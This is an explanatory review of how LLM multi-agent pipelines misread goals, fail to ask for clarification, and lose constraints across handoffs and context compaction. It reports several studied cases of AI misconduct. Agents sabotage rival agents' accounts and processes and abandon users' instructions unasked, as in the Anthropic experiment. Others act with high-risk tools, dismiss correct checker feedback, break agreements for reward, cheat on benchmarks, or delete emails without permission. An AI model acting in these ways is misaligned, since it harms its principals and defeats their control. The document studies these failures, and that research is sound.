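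Some failures have no faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looks for the first action after which a run could no longer reach the right result. Most of the failures it studied had no such action, because the agent had left something undone. Failing to ask a question is an omission of this kind.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by testing whether a diagnosis leads to a successful rerun. Telling the purchasing agent to confirm the arrival date would pass that test, even though the misreading happened two steps earlier. That fix may be enough for someone who wants to prevent the next late delivery.

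### From failed runs to deployed systems

Benchmarks are useful for studying silent misunderstanding because they come with reference answers. A researcher can see that a run failed even if every agent in it treated it as a success. Outside a benchmark, someone usually has to notice the failure.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines problems that people noticed and reported. It narrows 22,848 closed issue reports from 21 open-source projects to 944 about multi-agent systems. The most common type concerned how the software coordinates and runs the agents. In one report, a manager agent passed structured data to a tool that expected plain text, and validation failed. The search agent's answer would have passed validation, so nobody would have had a reason to report it.

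Tasks with a reference answer are usually worded precisely so that the answer is not open to dispute, which makes them harder to misread than an instruction like "delivery by Friday". Benchmarks built from such tasks may therefore understate misunderstanding in ordinary work. But studies of older models may overstate it for current ones, and there is no good way to tell from these studies which effect is larger.

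Many of these studies also keep only the failures. Zhang and colleagues dropped every system that solved its task, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of agents that deliberate over several rounds, uses only incorrect runs. This excludes near misses, such as the valve order that went to supplier A by luck despite the misreading. It also leaves no successful runs for comparison. If agents neglect to ask for clarification just as often in successful runs, that omission explains little about why a run failed.

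Using language models as annotators adds another source of error, which a high rate of agreement with human judgments can hide. Rehman and colleagues tested their automatic filter on 500 issue reports, of which people judged 102 to be relevant. The filter agreed with people on 90.4% of the reports, but high agreement was fairly easy to reach because most reports were irrelevant. The published counts imply that it missed 20 of the 102 relevant reports, and it tended to miss those whose relevance was clear only from context. In *Worse Together*, Claude models judged whether agents had made unsupported claims about people, and nobody checked those judgments against human ones. The success rates did not depend on these judgments because they came directly from the logs. For silent misunderstanding, the worst case is an annotator that makes the same mistake as the agent, such as taking "delivery"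 to mean dispatch, because it will mark the trace as sound.

The categories used to count failures also cause problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to fit three cases into MAST and finds that one has no clear place. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that separate teams had arrived at overlapping categories, which is some evidence that the broad groups are real. The overlap is weaker evidence for their own scheme, because they built it by merging the categories in those same papers, including MAST's.

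### Sampling failures that nobody noticed

Studies of failures estimate the share of known failures that involve a silent misunderstanding, but someone who runs a pipeline wants to know what share of all its runs contain one.

Suppose a pipeline places 10,000 orders and misreads a requirement in 200 of them. Buyers notice and report 20 of these. The company also knows of all 180 other failures, such as crashes. A study of the 200 known failures would find that misreadings cause 10% of them, but the true share is 200 of 380, or 53%. Collecting more complaints wouldn't correct this, because they would still include only the misreadings that buyers notice and report.

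Estimating the total number of failures by comparing two ways of finding them is likely to give too low a figure. If buyers report 40 misread orders and an automated judge finds 50, with 20 on both lists, the judge has found half of the reported cases. Assuming it also found half of the unreported ones gives a total of about 100. But if an order looks plausible to the buyer, the judge is likely to miss it too, so both miss more cases than the calculation allows.

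A fair estimate needs a random sample of all runs, including those that passed every check and drew no complaint. It also needs an independent record of what the principal meant. For example, just after a buyer submits an order, the company could ask the buyer what the goods are for and when they must arrive, and withhold the answer from the agents. Annotators could then compare that answer with the trace. None of the studies above took a random sample of all runs from a deployed system.

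A company could use a language model to read the sample, provided it measured the model's mistakes. Let p be the true share of misunderstood runs, s the share of those runs that the judge flags, and a the share of sound runs that it flags by mistake. The share of all runs that it flags is then

f = ps + (1 − p)a

which rearranges to

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

If the judge flags 3% of runs, catches 60% of the misunderstood ones and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, the true share of misunderstood runs is about 1.7%. If it wrongly flags only 1% of the sound ones, the true share doubles to 3.4%. The estimate also depends on the catch rate. Suppose the company measured the 60% on planted misunderstandings, but the judge catches only 20% of real ones, a drop similar to the one Xu and Gao found for their classifier. If the judge still wrongly flags 2% of sound runs, the true share would be about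 5.6%.

Having people read the runs avoids some of this uncertainty but is slow. If 1% of runs contain a silent misunderstanding, estimating that share to within half a percentage point requires about 1,500 randomly chosen runs. Reading them at the pace of Zhang and colleagues' annotators would take almost 700 hours, and those annotators already knew that every run had failed. The company could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from orders that seem likely to be misread, such as those with vague deadlines, and weighting the results to match the full set of orders, but it would still have to read some orders that look clear.

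## Why agents seldom notice or ask

MAST counts how often failed runs contain an agent that should have asked for clarification, but it doesn't explain why the agent didn't ask. In the valve order, the pipeline could have repaired the misread deadline by itself only if the search agent had noticed that "delivery" might not mean dispatch, judged the doubt worth raising, had a channel to someone who knew the answer, and ruled out supplier B once the answer came. All four steps are necessary, so their probabilities multiply. An agent that managed each step 80% of the time would repair only 41% of its misreadings.

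### Noticing a problem

An agent can notice a problem only if the problem changes what appears in its context. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested agents on requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations matched that name. They kept the request the same but varied what the search tool returned. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking.

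| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The three newer models were careful whenever the tool's results contained a hint of a second reservation. Without a hint, they cancelled the first reservation about as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in that case without asking every time. If everything an agent can read is the same in two situations, it must act without asking first equally often in both.

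Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail service benchmark. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newer models still did so in about one in five.

However, not every failure between agents comes from overlooking what a partner knows. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) reviewed 242 MAST traces labelled as misalignment between agents, and could clearly restate only 39 as cases where one agent failed to account for another's role, knowledge or intentions. Since 217 of the 242 traces came from a single framework, the share may well differ in other frameworks.

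### Judging it worth raising

An agent that recognises an ambiguity may still go ahead without mentioning it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?" when there are several films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models recognised 55–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, no model sought clarification on more than 5%, and GPT-4.1 did so on 0.3%. Most models asked even less often when also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

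The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Much of its apparent recognition therefore came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. The models also had instructions to answer directly, which would discourage them from asking for clarification.

Still, agents with tools show a similar pattern. Most of the earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested could report that there were two reservations when asked separately, yet most of those still cancelled the first one in at least a quarter of runs. A prompt line limiting the agents to what the user's words authorised cut the average rate of these cancellations from 54% to 9%. The agents could evidently hold back, although the line also made them hesitate more when there was only one reservation.

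Su and Cardie suspect training is responsible, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that developers mainly train models to answer questions and give them little guidance on when to ask one.

Agents show the same tendency when mistakes could do serious harm. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into the instructions for seven models, including GPT-5.2, and let the agents question a simulated user. Some of the operating-system and database tasks involved high-risk tools. When the instructions for these tasks lacked a necessary value or rested on a false assumption, the agents used a high-risk tool before clarifying or refusing in over 70% of cases.

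Agents seem most likely to ask questions when they are stuck. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints ambiguous, or left them out. The 20,160 runs used five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the original constraints fell by 73.0 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete unfinished tasks but would not prevent most of the constraint violations.

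Part of that 73-point fall was unavoidable, because half of these versions left the constraint out entirely and an agent can't obey a rule it has never seen. But the result closely fits the valve order, where the deadline was a constraint and misreading it didn't stop the search agent from finishing.

People are not reliably better than agents at asking for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models in a shared task and finds that people rarely asked about an ambiguous reference, whereas the models sometimes asked at once. People instead acted on a guess and sorted out any confusion later, which is reasonable when the partner will still be there to object.

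### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asked about every possible doubt would be useless, so it needs some way to choose. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose weighing what the agent expects to gain from a question against the effort it costs the user. In a simple version, p is the chance that the agent's reading is wrong, L is the loss from acting on the wrong reading, and c is the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

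pL > c

Suppose the search agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it has misread "delivery", which the buyer may have meant as arrival. If it has, ordering from B costs the buyer $4,300 more than ordering from A. The expected loss is 0.2 × $4,300 = $860, so a question that costs less than $860 is worth asking. If replying takes $10 of the buyer's time, even a 0.25% chance of a misreading would justify the question.

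This calculation assumes that the agent would otherwise order from B. It could instead order from A to be safe, which would waste $700 if the buyer only cared about dispatch, for an expected waste of 0.8 × $700 = $560. Ordering from A is the cheaper guess, so the question is worth up to $560. If both suppliers' valves would arrive by Thursday, the question would be worth nothing, because the answer wouldn't change the order. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) similarly recommends asking when the answer would affect what happens next.

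Theories that assign a value to information predict that a question's value also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes this prediction and traces the idea behind the theories to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In the valve order, a question loses most of its value once the purchasing agent has placed an order it can't cancel.

The search agent had neither of the numbers it needed for this calculation. It had no doubt about its reading, so its estimate of p would have been close to zero. It didn't know that a delay would cost $5,000, and could see only the $700 difference in price. If an agent puts p at 0.1% and L at $700, it will calculate that asking is worth 70 cents.

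Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter standard that doesn't depend on such estimates. Before acting, an agent must confirm each claim the action relies on, get the user's answer about it, or tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. This protects against an overconfident agent, but the agent has to ask whenever a tool might have left out a second match. That seems worth the trouble for a $9,400 order, though not for every small choice.

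Well-chosen questions can help agents succeed without adding many steps. Deng and colleagues trained a separate model to ask clarifying questions on behalf of agents doing customer-service tasks. Across five different agents, it raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. In one comparison, the untrained model intervened 4.2 times per task, and the success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it intervened 1.3 times per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%.

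### Having someone to ask

An agent may have a good question but no way to reach anyone who can answer it. *MAC* (2025) considers systems in which a manager agent passes a user's request to specialists, and distinguishes four designs: no agent may question the user, only the manager may, only the specialists may, or both may. If only the planner in the valve pipeline could reach the buyer, the search agent would have to ask the planner, which might have only the buyer's original phrase to go on. The planner would then have to recognise that it couldn't answer and pass the question on to the buyer.

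In the runs by Huang and colleagues, how often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses (the programs that assemble an agent's context and run its tools) than between models. If a company's agents never ask questions, changing the harness may therefore help more than buying a better model.

Letting agents ask questions can also do harm. When Bao and colleagues tried it, success on operating-system and database tasks rose by an average of 19.8 points in cases where a value was missing. But on tasks that relied on outside services, which the agents couldn't inspect, success fell by about 25 points when the instruction was ambiguous. Some agents began to format their tool calls incorrectly once they could also write questions, and others gave up after an ordinary technical error.

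Agents can also fill a channel with false information. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) simulated a house where two agents, each able to see only part of it, had to move and clean objects together. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, letting the agents exchange messages reduced how often they chose the same action at the same time from 94% to 1.5%, but their success rate also fell, from 71% to 53%.

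About two-thirds of the things the agents mentioned in their messages were things neither had seen. When messages no longer used up a turn, the agents sent more than three times as many, and success fell further, to 41%. Messaging lowered success with all three models in the study, though all three are now old.

### Acting on the answer

An agent that asks the right question may not use the answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) therefore uses one score for how often an agent that asks picks the right question, and another for how often it picks the right question and then makes progress.

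Agents sometimes reject correct information. In *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents solved puzzles in 400 conversations. In one type of puzzle, the agents had to reproduce a pattern on a three-by-three grid, where one agent could place only X's and the other only O's. During one attempt, a checking tool correctly reported one remaining difference from the target pattern. Both agents declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the report on "an error in the verification system".

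The pairs solved 60.5% of the puzzles. Agents failed to use feedback in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because unsuccessful conversations ran to the 30-turn limit and so gave agents more chances to ignore feedback.

Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions such as "trust tool results over intuition" and "change strategy after two failures". Success rose to 70.5% in 200 further conversations. They had based the instructions on failures on the same four kinds of puzzle, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

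An agent can also accept an answer that doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, the two newer models made 14 account changes after they had questioned whether they had the right account. Ten of these changes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that singled out one. A buyer who replied "yes, delivery by Friday" would give the search agent the same kind of ambiguous answer.

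### A negotiation game

Agents that can talk freely, and have every reason to, may still fail to agree on a good plan. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a game in which two agents buy resources from a shared pool. Each agent has private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. In each of four rounds, the agents can send up to five messages each before they buy at the same time. If together they try to buy more of a resource than the pool holds, both score zero.

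The study covered 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six pairings. Yao and colleagues measured the conflict between the agents' goals by dividing the best total the pair could reach by the sum of what each could earn alone. If each could earn 100 points alone but they could earn at most 100 together, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1.0 means that both can reach their own best score.

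As baselines, they tested each model alone with all the information and ran games without messages. To rule out scenarios that were too hard, they kept only those that every model could solve alone at the first attempt. In the table, efficiency is the pair's score as a share of the best possible total.

| Ratio | Efficiency without messages | Efficiency with messages | Rounds within supply, without messages | Rounds within supply, with messages |
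|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 (some conflict) | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 (no conflict) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Talking helped a great deal, but even agents whose goals didn't conflict missed about 13% of the points. Yao and colleagues identify four ways the pairs went wrong.

One reason was a lack of shared history. When the researchers reset one agent's context after every round in some games, the share of rounds that reached the best total fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, although Sonnet did slightly better. Agents also settled for equal splits that ignored what their projects needed. They asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those fell short of the best total.

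Some pairs agreed on a division and then bought something else. An automated judge found abandoned agreements in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents overdrew the pool. In some cases, the agent that had proposed the division made a new plan without referring to it. In others, it broke the agreement after noticing a higher reward, which looks more like a broken promise than a misunderstanding.

The remaining problem was that agents stuck to an early plan. They repeated the same purchases only 0.6% of the time after overdrawing the pool, but 29.2% of the time after a round that broke no limit but earned less than it could have. An overdraw gave both agents a score of zero, so they knew that something had gone wrong, but they had no sign that a mediocre round could have gone better.

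Yao and colleagues tested whether missing information explained the failures by running 120 more games in which Qwen and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects from the start. Efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, and the judge found mistaken beliefs about the partner in 1.0% of rounds, down from 37.5%. But the pairs reached the best total no more often than before, abandoned agreements almost as often, and repeated mediocre plans about twice as often. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with human ones, but the scores and purchases came directly from the game.

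### Do misreadings persist because nobody reacts?

These findings support an argument for expecting silent misunderstandings in agent pipelines:

1. A misreading comes to light only if something reacts to it.
2. Agents seldom react to misreadings.
3. Nothing else in a pipeline reacts to them.
4. Misreadings therefore persist until the work is finished.

Abbaschian reasons in much the same way about the letter to the defence ministry.

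The argument works only if "react" means the same thing throughout. If it means that a participant objects, misreadings can come to light without a reaction, because a failing software test or a rejected order also exposes them. If those events count as reactions too, many things in a pipeline react besides the agents. The app that kept rejecting the phone agent's login in the MAST trace reacted in this sense, and so did the game that gave both agents zero.

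Agents also react more often than they used to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model, initially unaware of each other, worked on one program. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each of several Claude models.

In each case the agents soon mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction. They locked one another's accounts and wrote scripts to shut down rival processes. But with Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then reversed its actions. In many of the truces, the agents explained the conflicting instructions to each other, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force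 or remained unsettled.

A truce between agents is not always what their principals wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents gave up on their users' instructions without asking those users. The problem was also hard to miss, because the agents' work kept disappearing. Visibility mattered in the reservation test too, where the newer models were careful only when the tool showed or hinted at a second match. Both results show that newer models are much better at repairing trouble they can see, but this helps less when a misreading causes no visible trouble.

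Whether anything else reacts depends on the misreading. Nothing reacted to the valve order because an order from B was valid. Designers can build in a reaction, as Zhao and colleagues did in the retail test by changing the lookup to withhold the account until the customer gave a matching street address. This made wrong-account changes impossible as long as the customer knew the address and told the truth, and the agents completed as many tasks as when only one customer had that name.

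So the conclusion holds for a narrower group of misreadings. A misreading is likely to persist if it leads to a valid result, nothing in any agent's context conflicts with it, and nobody compares the result with what the principal meant.

Better models may make silent misreadings a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a pipeline makes 100 misreadings, of which 60 cause a visible failure and 40 are silent. If its agents repair 30 of the visible ones, 70 misreadings remain, and 57% of them are silent. If newer agents repair 57 of the visible ones, only 43 remain, but 93% of them are silent. The pipeline is more reliable, but an operator who looks only for visible failures will now miss nearly all the remaining misreadings.

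## How goals drift across handoffs

A pipeline can also lose the principal's goal gradually, as when "by Friday" became "by the end of the week" and then "by Sunday". This goal drift builds up over several steps, unlike a single misreading at one handoff.

A deliberate change of plan is also different from drift. If the buyer writes on Wednesday that Monday will do, the buyer has changed the goal.

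An agent working alone can also drift as its earlier actions pile up in its context. When the context is nearly full, the harness usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent then continues from the summary, much as it would from another agent's handoff.

### Repeated rewording

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One chain, which used Thai, began with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. By the tenth round, a bus had received the fine, now in dollars. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. A reader who saw only that version would have had no way to know that the original described a fine.

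The rate of loss depended on the route. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B lost facts about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter prompts and less randomness in the output reduced the loss.

Such errors don't necessarily cancel out. In 50-step chains with older models, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, told each model to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it or continue it. For properties such as toxicity and length, they fitted a straight line:

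final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is close to zero, chains end up in roughly the same place wherever they started. Perez and colleagues call this end point an attractor and found that looser instructions produced stronger attractors. Texts at the end of a chain often differed markedly from those after one step, so testing a single handoff can miss a bias that ten handoffs would amplify.

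Few pipelines reword a request 50 times, and translating a news story is not much like delegating a task, so these chains are better evidence of how rewording goes wrong than of how quickly a working pipeline would drift.

### Constraints that disappear or lose their force

A handoff can mention a constraint without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a company can't send out a document because it lacks a required security approval. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later, and the next agent asks to send the document.

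The reviewing agent correctly identified the obstacle in all 1,296 test cases. Handoffs that carried the reviewer's finding forward directly always preserved the requirement. When a model compressed the finding over several simulated steps, the requirement was weaker or missing in 97.2% of cases, and the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9%. Handoffs that left the matter for someone else to resolve weakened fewer requirements (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). The tests deliberately put requirements under strain and told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

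In a separate comparison, light summaries weakened a quarter of the requirements without causing any forbidden actions. A company that checked only the agents' actions would have found nothing wrong until a later agent relied on the weakened requirements.

Compaction often removes constraints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted no emails before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Across their wider tests, which mostly used smaller open models, summaries and other forms of compaction kept 17% of such constraints on average.

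Stronger models also lose constraints, some far more than others. In Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents had to recreate a program under three rules against cheating. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Some agents did cheat, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain the cheating.

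Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the limits on what to change and 35.9% of the instructions about how to work. This is likely because the summary focuses on what the agent needs to continue. The agent can also recover many requirements from its own files, but a finished file seldom shows what the user ruled out.

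Separate agents lose details in a similar way. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested a coordinating agent that delegated programming to others. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), it had the name of an input field the program needed but didn't pass it on. One program looked under the wrong field names and never read the contract it was supposed to review. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, cite a finance test in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0% in a single agent loop to 85% when a coordinator delegated to subagents.

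### Subgoals that replace the goal

Dividing a task gives each agent a smaller goal, which serves the principal only under certain conditions. The comparison agent in the valve pipeline had to find the cheapest supplier on its list. This goal served the principal as long as every supplier on the list could deliver in time.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model on 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with ethical ones. One task was to write a policy for treating patients who might have sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, teams scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 with refusals excluded.

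Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to agents that worked on narrow subproblems and dropped constraints that applied to the whole task. Agents also worked around teammates who had raised a constraint. When those teammates refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the final proposal reflected only the views of the agents that had cooperated.

### Goals taken over from another agent's work

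Most later work builds on an experiment with a simulated investment fund. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no instruction to switch. The main drift score is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

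When the prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

A harder version had the agent pursue profit first, as a means of reducing emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. All four models were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them.

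Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents were losing track of an instruction now far back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift fell sharply in most cases. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

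An agent that receives another agent's history may inherit its drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models. On their own, they showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Each model then took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 quarters, and ran it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

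After a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 fully returned to its original goal. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. This would leave the principal with the wrong shares whether the cause was a changed goal or poor portfolio management. Menon and colleagues count it as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget.

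The effect was much weaker in a second setting, where agents ordered a queue of emergency patients. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. All of these models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may well be more resistant. But general capability doesn't seem to be enough, since GPT-5 mini recovered more reliably than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 when each took over the drifting fund.

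### Debates that get worse

Agents that discuss a task rather than passing it along can also wander away from it. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, had three agents debate each task for seven rounds, and scored their joint answer after each round. If M<sub>r</sub> is the score after round r, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

FOCUS<sub>r</sub> = M<sub>r</sub> − M<sub>r−1</sub>

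A debate has problem drift when these changes add up to a negative number over a series of rounds.

With Llama 3.1 70B, 7–21% of debates drifted at some point on reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following tasks, compared with 75–89% on summarising, paraphrasing and translation. Part of this difference probably comes from the scoring, because a small rewording can lower a similarity score, while a multiple-choice score falls only when the answer changes from right to wrong. Fewer than half of the drifting debates recovered on every task, with 45% recovering on ethics questions and 9% on translation.

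Scores can fall even when agents are still pursuing the original goal. Eight experts examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates and most often found a lack of progress (60 cases), poor feedback (45) or a lack of clarity (43). In 35 cases, the agents had failed to follow the task, which is the closest category to goal drift. In the others, the agents seem to have understood the task but kept changing a good answer.

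### How small losses add up

Suppose a constraint has a 97% chance of surviving each handoff. If losses are independent, its chance of surviving ten is 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 74%. The chance that five such constraints all survive is 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 22%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to a chain that loses 3% of the principal's intent at each step. For all five constraints to have a 90% chance of surviving ten handoffs, each would need a 99.8% chance of surviving each handoff.

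The calculation assumes both that one constraint's survival tells us nothing about another's, and that the risk of loss is the same at every handoff. The figures from Salle and colleagues allow a rough test of both. If each model lost the three rules independently and at equal rates, its average loss would predict how often a summary keeps all three:

| Model | Average number of rules missing | All three kept, predicted | All three kept, observed |
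|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 0.1% | 1% |

The predictions are close, so multiplying the chances for different rules seems reasonable within one model, but it may not be elsewhere. If a pipeline always lost its five constraints together, for example by cutting off the end of a message, all five would survive ten handoffs 74% of the time rather than 22%.

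Assuming a constant risk does much worse. Across the models, about 69% of the rules remained after the first compaction. At that rate, only 3% would remain after ten compactions, but 36% did. The first summary lost the most rules, and those that survived it tended to last.

One reason is that the average combines models with very different rates of loss. Suppose half of all constraints always survive a handoff and the other half survive 94% of the time. The average is still 97%, but after ten handoffs 77% remain instead of 74%, because the fragile ones disappear early. The gap grows as the rates move further apart. So a company can't reliably estimate the loss over ten handoffs by testing one, and should test chains as long as the ones it uses.

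### What a later agent can recover

A later agent may be much more capable than the one that dropped a constraint, but there is a limit to what it can reconstruct. Let G be the principal's goal, X the first message about it, and Y a second message that an agent writes from X alone. The mutual information I(G; X) measures, in bits, how much reading X reduces uncertainty about G on average. By the data processing inequality,

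I(G; Y) ≤ I(G; X)

Rewriting a message can preserve information about the goal or lose it, but can't add any.

Suppose half of all buyers want their goods to arrive by Friday and half want them dispatched by then. Which of the two a buyer wants is one bit of information. If a buyer writes "must arrive by Friday", the message contains that bit. If the planner shortens both kinds of request to "delivery by Friday", it loses the bit, and the search agent can only guess. If 90% of buyers wanted arrival, always guessing arrival would be right 90% of the time but would fail every buyer who wanted dispatch.

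The limit applies only when the agent has no other source of information about the goal. An agent that rereads the buyer's request has all the information in X, however badly the planner summarised it. An agent that asks the buyer, or looks up the date of the repair job, may learn more than X contained.

Rereading also makes a constraint more likely to survive repeated handoffs. If ten agents each read the original and each has a 3% chance of overlooking a constraint, the tenth still has a 97% chance of knowing about it. The chance that all ten notice it is still only 74%, but a later agent no longer inherits an earlier one's mistake and may be able to correct it.

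Experiments support restoring the original information. Sun and colleagues added the full description of the obstacle back to 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. The receiving agents then recognised the obstacle in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The benefit was smaller in the inbox experiment. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30.

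### The cost of passing on the original

One objection to giving every agent the original is that it takes up context. A 200-token request given to ten agents uses only 2,000 tokens, but a 100,000-token conversation would use a million, and a constraint buried in it might have little effect. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this dilution, in which a constraint is still present but has less influence, from deletion by compaction.

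A pipeline can avoid much of this problem by copying the principal's instructions word for word and shortening everything else. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that constraints disappear because agents rewrite the context, not because they shorten it. It cites a programming test in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them and cost less. This evidence is indirect, because the test measured how many tasks were solved rather than whether constraints survived, but copying a short instruction adds so little text that it is worth doing anyway.

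A harder objection is that the original request may not make clear what the principal meant. In the valve order, the buyer wrote "delivery by Friday", so rereading the request would not have helped the search agent. A message can also depend on things its new reader has never seen. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, found that 54% of 480 replies from agents to simulated users were unusable, mostly because they referred to unseen material or used labels the agent had invented. An agent that receives a buyer's note asking for "the same terms as last time" has a similar problem.

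Stating the original goal clearly may not be enough to prevent drift. In the investment experiments, several models continued their predecessor's drift even though the correct goal was in the prompt throughout.

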